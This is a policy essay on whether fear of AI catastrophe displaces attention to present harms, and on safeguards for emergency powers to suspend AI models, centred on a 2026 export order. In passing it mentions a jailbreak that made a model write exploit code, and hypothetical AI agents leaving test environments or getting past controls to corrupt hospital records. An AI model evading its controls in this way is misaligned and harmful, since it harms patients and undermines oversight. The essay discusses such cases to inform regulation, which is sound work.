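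A fall in present harms' share of attention doesn't prove that concern about catastrophe has displaced them. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 20 days a year on AI, 15 of them on present harms. After an alarming incident, it spends 40 days on AI, still with 15 on present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 75% to about 38%, but the number of days hasn't changed. If the committee had stayed at 20 days and spent 12 of them on catastrophe, it would have had only eight left for present harms, seven fewer than before.

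The claim became prominent in 2023, although some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already worried that stories about superintelligence distracted the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, and called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse.

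In June the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) reports that the editorial compared the alarm to "a magician's sleight of hand" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna accused corporate laboratories of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios. An essay in Noema said that talk of AI catastrophe could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers.

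Some people who fear extinction make the reverse claim. A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, lists several of their retorts before arguing the other side. Among them are that the complaint about distraction itself distracts from possible extinction, and that laws already address present harms while few address extinction-level threats. Price explains that neglecting catastrophe might be the more serious mistake because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason not to neglect catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that either subject crowds out the other, and Price himself wants the same community to work on both.

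### Experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the public version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

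Each experiment compared four groups. One read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm, the likelihood of that harm within ten years, or the impact if it happened. If existential headlines displace concern about immediate harms, ratings of those harms should fall.

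| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

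Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also adjusted their results for the number of tests. After that adjustment, the existential headlines still raised the belief that AI could cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 1 they also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harm, which is the opposite of displacement.

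The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 tested the same question with more people and found a small rise. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on that rise, so Study 3 is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2. Unlike Study 2, Study 3 had no British participants, and everyone rated all the harms instead of one of each kind. A simple average of the two results is a fall of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. If existential headlines do reduce concern about immediate harms, they probably don't reduce it by much.

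The experiments leave out much of what worries the critics. Participants could rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, while a legislator with limited time has to choose between subjects. Participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, whereas the critics have in mind years of coverage. Comparing them with people who read nothing shows the effect of adding stories about extinction, but a newspaper that runs such a story may drop one about biased lending to make room. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and for a petition, though their article concentrates on the ratings. Even a perfect survey of opinion couldn't show what legislators do, because they may respond more to lobbyists, party leaders or a single frightening incident than to the public's average level of concern.

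### Public attention in 2023 and 2026

Before these experiments, the main evidence was Erich Grunewald's 2023 review of indicators, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses in its assessment. Grunewald looked at Google searches from January 2022 onwards, among other indicators. He found that interest in algorithmic bias and in most organisations that study present harms held steady or grew after the risk of extinction from AI became a major news story in spring 2023.

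Grunewald also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches on other subjects. When they rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright tended to fall by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, tended to rise by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He admitted that his model probably left out other causes of these changes, and a search for "copyright" may have nothing to do with AI.

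The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treated the question as contested. It contrasted Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. A newer survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared an audience's answers before and after a book talk at Harvard, but its questions were about the risk and priority of an existential disaster, so it can't show whether concern about present harms fell.

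In the summer of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed were a harsher test than any experiment, because they exposed people to far more than five headlines. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. That figure might have fallen if fear of extinction had displaced everyday worries.

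Concern about at least one present harm grew among Democrats. About two-thirds told the Associated Press they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In the same week, 63% of the 2,064 adults in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The three-point rise may be due to chance because the sample was small.

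These polls are evidence against a large displacement of public concern, but they can't rule out a small one. People may have become more hostile to AI in general, which would raise every worry and hide any competition between them. The spread of data centres could explain the environmental figure even if the debate about extinction had no effect on it. The questions also didn't cover wrongly refused loans.

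*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each had to pick from a list of 24 the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities had 21.6%. Neither present harms nor catastrophic risks dominated the top of the list, though a single survey can't show what experts would have chosen if nobody had warned of extinction.

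### What legislators did

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into two steps. Talk of existential risk must have some effect, such as leading politicians to draft laws about future systems, and that effect must reduce attention to present harms. They found little support for either step. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction and dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers.

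Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter helped to start the dispute, but anyone can check these examples. A bigger problem is that critics can pick examples too. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 emphasised existential risk, and only one of its four roundtables on risks covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That reply doesn't cover Britain's later plan for a domestic bill on "tomorrow's models, not today's". But the government never published the bill, so nobody can tell what else Parliament would have dropped to pass it.

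*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's warning that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. In the EU, the powers over frontier AI started on time in 2026 while the rules on hiring and credit were delayed, but officials attributed the delay to missing standards and authorities.

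Counting laws seems a firmer test than trading examples. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws for 2025. Only three states had a frontier safety law by July 2026, so at least 128 of those 131 laws, or about 98%, were mainly about something else. It therefore seems unlikely that state legislators had stopped working on other AI problems.

But "something else" includes more than present harms. A law that funds AI research or sets up a study group would fall into the 98% without protecting anyone, yet it counts as much as a law that lets injured people sue. The count also doesn't show how many laws on lending or hiring would have passed if nobody had feared a catastrophe. Someone could use the same figure to argue the reverse, that present harms had crowded out catastrophe by 128 laws to three. A simpler explanation is that a state needs only one law for a handful of frontier developers, but may need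 many for schools, chatbots, elections and hospitals.

A better test would track individual bills in similar states, only some of which took up a frontier bill, and check whether bills on present harms then died more often in the committees that handled the frontier bill. Even this could mislead, because a state like California passes many AI laws of every kind, which would make it look as if attention to one subject helps the other. In 2025 its governor signed the frontier act and vetoed limits on software that disciplines workers. Signing the act may have made the veto easier, or he may have disliked the limits anyway.

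### Money and staff

Grunewald's figures on grants also count against the third version, at least for 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a rise from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. The larger grant came a few months after attention to extinction peaked that spring. Ford also raised its support for DAIR from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timetable.

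These figures rule out a sudden collapse, but foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so any shift in their priorities might have shown up only later. Well-known organisations may also have kept their funding while smaller ones lost theirs.

Government money matters more to our loan applicant, since only a public body can enforce many of her rights. The £500 million that Burnham promised in November 2026, partly for testing frontier models, is about 29 times the yearly budget of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, but that budget had already been frozen for years when extinction by AI became a prominent political subject in 2023. Colorado isn't one of the three states with a frontier law, yet it set aside only $46,190 for the first year of enforcing its new act on automated decisions. Governments were underfunding these protections before they had frontier AI to spend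 on, and some that still don't spend on it underfund them too. Fear of catastrophe could be making the shortage worse, but we can't establish that without knowing what ministers would otherwise have done with the £500 million.

Competition for staff is more plausible, at least for some jobs. A machine-learning engineer can measure bias in a scoring system or look for dangerous capabilities in a frontier model, and few such engineers will work for a public salary. A discrimination lawyer, however, would not be moved to a team that tests whether models can help make a pathogen. Britain's AI Security Institute is the nearest thing to a documented case of displacement, because the government dropped algorithmic bias from the institute's stated agenda when renaming it. Even there, ministers may have been more concerned about national security than about extinction.

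### Whether one statute would reduce the competition

Whether AI rules are in one act or several would hardly affect public concern, because few voters know or care. It could matter a good deal in a legislature, where time is scarce.

Suppose a committee can give any AI bill 20 hours. If one bill contains both sets of rules and the frontier chapter takes 16 hours, the rights chapter gets four. A separate rights bill would get 20 hours if the legislature took it up, and none if it didn't. So a single statute helps our applicant when the alternative is no rights bill. That is most likely just after a frightening incident, when legislators want to act quickly on frontier models. A single statute hurts her when legislators would have passed a rights bill anyway, because her protections then compete with the frontier rules for the same hours. The dispute over discrimination in the EU's Code of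 Practice was a similar competition within a single law.

Audits that address both present harms and catastrophic risks, such as those Brauner and Chan proposed in TIME, would ease the competition for money, but Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs would remain. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential disaster, so a regulator with one team of engineers would still have to decide how much of the team's time to spend on that work.

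Whichever form a legislature chooses, it could require its regulators to publish the staff hours and money they spend each year on complaints, bias tests and frontier evaluations. If the hours spent on complaints fell each time a new model caused alarm, the applicant's representatives could use the figures to show the legislature how much staff time complaints like hers had lost.

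## When emergency powers over AI conflict with individual rights

An official can use a power over catastrophic risk exactly as the act intends and still take away something the same act promised people. For example, shutting down a model that could help someone make a pathogen may also stop a hospital from using it to sort X-rays. A legislature can ease a competition for staff by funding more of them, but more money won't resolve this conflict. The nearest real case is an export order, issued under a law that Congress had not written for AI, that made Anthropic shut down its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026.

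### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak that made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw.

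On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Mythos or Fable. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

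Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an export might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

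It was also doubtful whether a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server receives an export. The department had said in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the department's new reading "a considerable stretch", while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

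The government and the company disagreed about the facts too. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the channel that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

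Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, so the results don't settle whether it or the government was right.

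No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). LawAI's Bullock left open whether the order was justified, but objected that a government caught by surprise had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process.

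### Suspending a model that hospitals use

The MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting Fable, Tom's Hardware reported. Those that had built it into their work lost it without warning, according to The Next Web. But the model had been public for only three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it. Losing a model they had used for two years would be much more disruptive.

Suppose 40 hospitals use a frontier model to identify the most urgent scans, and a benefits agency uses it to check disability claims. Testers then find a way to make it guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, and a regulator suspends it for 45 days. Doctors go back to reading scans in order of arrival, and three patients die whose scans the model would have moved up the queue. The agency falls 60,000 claims behind.

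Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places would ask whether the suspension was proportionate. This test has four steps, and an order that interferes with people's rights must pass all of them. A useful precedent is *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court quashed a Treasury order that barred the country's whole financial sector from dealing with an Iranian bank the Treasury linked to Iran's nuclear programme.

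The order must have a legitimate aim. Preventing mass deaths clearly is one, but the aim is so important and the danger so uncertain that a regulator could use it to justify an order against almost any capable model. The regulator could also use it to hide another aim, such as punishing a developer that has criticised the government. A court can check this only if the regulator has to name a specific danger, such as the model helping someone make one class of pathogen, rather than "AI safety" in general.

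The order must also be suitable, meaning that it must help achieve its aim. If three rival models give the same instructions, a terrorist can switch to one of those. Maldonado uses this reasoning in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* to conclude that the June order did not improve security if Anthropic's claim about other models was true. CEPA, a think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt the people who defend networks against attack. In *Bank Mellat*, the Treasury lost partly because it had left alone other Iranian banks that posed much the same risk. But a regulator can't test every rival model over a weekend. It may reasonably think that removing one model would stop a few attackers, which seems worthwhile when a single attack could kill 100,000 people. Unless there is good evidence about the rivals, most orders will pass this step.

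Necessity is harder to establish. The regulator must show that a milder measure, such as a filter on biology questions, would not be enough. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That is probably enough for minor software flaws. But if a filter stops 99% of requests for help with a pathogen, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. The developer can lower this chance considerably by banning users after a few attempts. Still, no filter is quite as safe as switching the model off, so a court that required the alternative to be equally effective would approve every shutdown. Under the more flexible test in *Bank Mellat*, the court considers whether a milder measure would have worked "without unacceptably compromising" the objective, so a judge can accept slightly more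 risk. But for a rare catastrophe, nobody can estimate that extra risk with much confidence.

The last step is to decide whether the order strikes a fair balance between its benefits and the harm it does to people's rights. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the suspension must lower the chance of an attack by 3 in 100,000 to prevent as many deaths as it causes. One expert might estimate the reduction at 1 in 1,000, which would prevent 100 expected deaths. Another might estimate it at 1 in a million, which would prevent 0.1. Neither could prove the other wrong, because there is no record of such attacks to test the estimates against. The calculation also leaves out the 60,000 people waiting for benefits, and it doesn't account for patients and claimants bearing most of the harm from a measure that protects everybody.

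An exemption would improve the balance more than a better estimate would. If vetted hospital staff keep the scan-sorting tool, the three patients live and the chance of an attack hardly rises, because few terrorists would have access to the tool through a radiology department. The benefits agency could keep its tool on the same terms. However, an exemption only works when the danger comes from the model's users. If officials fear that the model itself will escape its developer's control, a hospital network is one of the worst places to leave it running. In that case, the patients depend on how well the hospital can manage without it.

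### Privacy and the customers of computing firms

A narrower order can require more surveillance. The June letter applied only to foreign nationals, but ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, points out that there is no simple way to sort hundreds of millions of users by citizenship without identifying each one. Anthropic could have kept serving its American users if it had collected everyone's passport details. It switched the models off instead, so those users lost access but did not have to give up their privacy.

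Lawmakers face the same choice when they try to find secret training runs by making cloud computing companies identify their customers. This requirement needn't affect many people. Suppose a modern chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly 30,000 chips working for three months. A student who rents one chip for a year uses less than 9,000 chip-hours. If the law required identification only above a million chip-hours a year, the student would stay anonymous, and a frontier developer would have to split its training run among about 70 false customers to escape notice.

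Finding someone who wants to misuse a finished model is much more intrusive, because that person needs only an ordinary account and a few conversations. With Fable, Anthropic began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. Those customers might include a patient asking about a diagnosis, or our loan applicant asking what to do about her debts.

Suppose 100 million people use a model and ten of them want to make a pathogen. A filter that flags nine of the ten, and one in 10,000 of the other users, will flag about 10,000 innocent people. They lose little if the model declines to answer them, but if the company reports everyone flagged to the police, more than 99.9% of the reports will be about innocent people. An act could therefore allow automatic blocking but require a judge's approval before an official learns who a user is.

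European law already has a rule for surveillance on this scale. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the CJEU held that a government may order telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic data only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only for a limited time and under independent review. The word "foreseeable" gives officials some room to act before an AI catastrophe is imminent. But a permanent danger would justify permanent surveillance, which the time limit is meant to prevent.

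### Disclosure, publication and free expression

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. American courts usually uphold laws that require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service, under a lenient test from 1985. They are stricter when a law makes a company express a view. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

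A developer's report that an agent left its test environment at 2 a.m. is a statement of fact, so a duty to file it should survive a compelled-speech challenge. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, since the developer could argue that the risk is disputed and that the state is forcing it to take a side. Drafters can reduce this legal risk by requiring test results and procedures rather than opinions.

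Limits on publishing a model could conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, because nobody can read the numbers and people publish them mainly so that others can run the model. A court might treat a ban on publishing weights as a rule about what a product does. The government would then have to show only that the ban serves an important interest and fits that interest reasonably closely. If the court saw a ban on ideas, the government would have to meet strict scrutiny, a much harder standard.

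Few cases have tested how this applies to dangerous technical information. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. In the long dispute over computer files for printing guns, the government changed its export rules and then argued that the constitutional claims no longer mattered (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). The Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok on national security grounds in January 2025, but that law concerned who owned the service, and the court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

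The export rules that Lutnick used exempt software that its owner has already published widely. According to Harvard Law Review, this exception reflects First Amendment values. It works badly for AI because nobody can recall published weights, so any check has to come before publication. American courts are most suspicious of restrictions imposed before publication. A law that requires a test before release, with a short deadline and a quick appeal, has a better chance in court than one that lets an official refuse permission indefinitely.

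### Secret evidence and the injured person

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and corrupts a patient's records, so a surgeon gives her the wrong treatment. To prove that the developer was careless, the patient needs the logs that show how the agent got past its controls. The regulator wants the logs kept secret because they would show other people how to repeat the attack.

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) is a discouraging example from American law. After a military aircraft crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it as a military secret, without any judge having read it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

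In Britain a judge can read secret evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded person's interests. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that suspected terrorists whose liberty is at stake must at least be told enough about the allegations to answer them. A closed hearing can also be pointless. After the UK Supreme Court held one in *Bank Mellat*, its president wrote that nothing in the secret judgment could have affected the outcome.

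In the patient's case, a judge could appoint an expert to read the logs and report, without describing the method, whether the developer had ignored known weaknesses. If even that report would reveal too much, the act could require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

Two further rules would impose little burden. Maldonado wants Congress to protect what developers tell the government about jailbreaks, so that they will report more. That protection should cover the report but not the logs behind it, or a company could shield its evidence by sending a copy to the regulator. An emergency order should also require the developer to preserve the model, because otherwise a person challenging an automated decision could not have the decision run again.

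### How an older emergency law has worked

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) shows which limits on emergency powers work. It lets the president block transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad.

The time limit in the U.S. National Emergencies Act has been weak. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the first one, declared over Iran in 1979, every year for more than four decades. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement. After the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes of this kind in 1983, Congress had to pass a resolution that the president can veto.

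A specific exemption has worked much better. Since 1988 the act has excluded "informational materials", such as books and films. When President Trump tried to remove TikTok from American app stores in 2020, a judge relied partly on this exclusion to block the ban hours before it took effect. The act's general wording gave slower protection. Trump used the act to impose tariffs from February 2025, and the Supreme Court did not strike them down until a year later. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) expects that ruling to matter for AI as well. Both cases suggest that a legislature should write the exemptions it cares about into the law rather than leave judges to derive them from a broad phrase.

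### Safeguards for a suspension power

| Safeguard | A possible rule | The order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The order lapses after 45 days unless a court extends it | It ended when the Commerce Department chose to withdraw it |
| Written reasons | The regulator names the danger and its evidence within three days | The letter gave no details of the security concern |
| Court review | A judge hears a challenge within a week, even if the order has ended | A customer sued, then dropped the case |
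| Confidential evidence | The judge and a cleared lawyer for the developer see all of it | The company received the evidence only orally |
| Essential services | Vetted hospitals and agencies keep access, unless the model itself is the danger | Selected US organisations regained Mythos after two weeks |

A time limit on an emergency order can prevent courts from reviewing it. The June order ended before any court had ruled on it, and under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a provisional order of the same length could begin and end before a court had the power to review it. An official could issue a series of short orders and never have to defend one in court. Courts should therefore be able to rule on an order that has already lapsed, and the regulator should need new evidence to issue a second order.

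Rasser proposes that a new agency review an urgent threat within 72 hours. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency produced a written determination within 30 days. He would also give the agency a range of remedies. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring, a moderate danger might require limiting access to fewer customers, and an acute threat would call for a full emergency order.

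Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, although developers spend months testing their models, because officials would only have to check one specific claim against results they already held from tests before release. This is reasonable if officials have those results and enough staff to use them. He says the US government's testing centre has about 30 people.

An exemption for essential services is open to abuse, because almost any customer can call itself essential. The act could list the eligible services in advance and require each to show every year that it could cope for 45 days without the model. This would also protect patients from an ordinary technical failure. It would not help patients abroad, such as those in Britain, who have no rights under an American statute. The Next Web reported that Britain asked for an exemption from the June order and was refused.

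The act could also provide compensation for losses when a court finds an order unlawful. It is harder to decide whether to compensate people when an order was lawful but turned out to be unnecessary. If the regulator had to pay every time, it might hesitate when the danger was real, but if it never paid, the patients' families would bear all of their losses.

### Whether rights and powers belong in one text

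All these safeguards limit a particular power, which is the best reason to put the rights and the power in the same act. Legislators could rely on general laws, such as a constitution or a human rights act, but a special law can remove much of their protection. The Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency's decisions in court. Anyone who challenged the June order had to find other grounds, such as arguing that the department had no authority to issue it.

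If one act contains both the emergency power to suspend AI systems and the exemption for hospitals, its drafters have to decide which prevails. If the two are in separate acts, a court may have to decide while the hospital's tool is offline. This is a reason to put the rights of people affected by the power in the same act. It gives much less reason to include a loan applicant's right to an explanation, which an emergency order seldom affects.

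The opposite fear is that safeguards will make a dangerous power look acceptable and officials will then use it for other ends. Events in 2026 gave some grounds for this fear. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the June order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it, and the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on comparable models from other companies. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, since Amazon's report was real and the controls ended in under three weeks, but without written reasons outsiders had no good way to tell.

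Some legislators would rather not create such a power. In September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the request by objecting. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, defended the objection, arguing that lawmakers first needed to understand AI regulation better. Because one senator can defeat such a request, the episode is weak evidence of how a majority would have voted.

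But without an act, the government remains free to improvise, as it did in June with almost none of the safeguards in the table. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process, although a large company with many lawyers would handle such a process more easily than a small one.

So the dispute depends largely on whether an act would replace the improvised powers or add to them. If officials could still use export controls whenever the new procedure was inconvenient, they would be following its safeguards only by choice. An act could require officials to use its procedure for any order that takes an AI model away from the public, whatever reason they give. That would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act, which excludes other federal restrictions only when they are based on catastrophic risk. National security officials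 would probably resist, because they would lose a faster and more secret tool.
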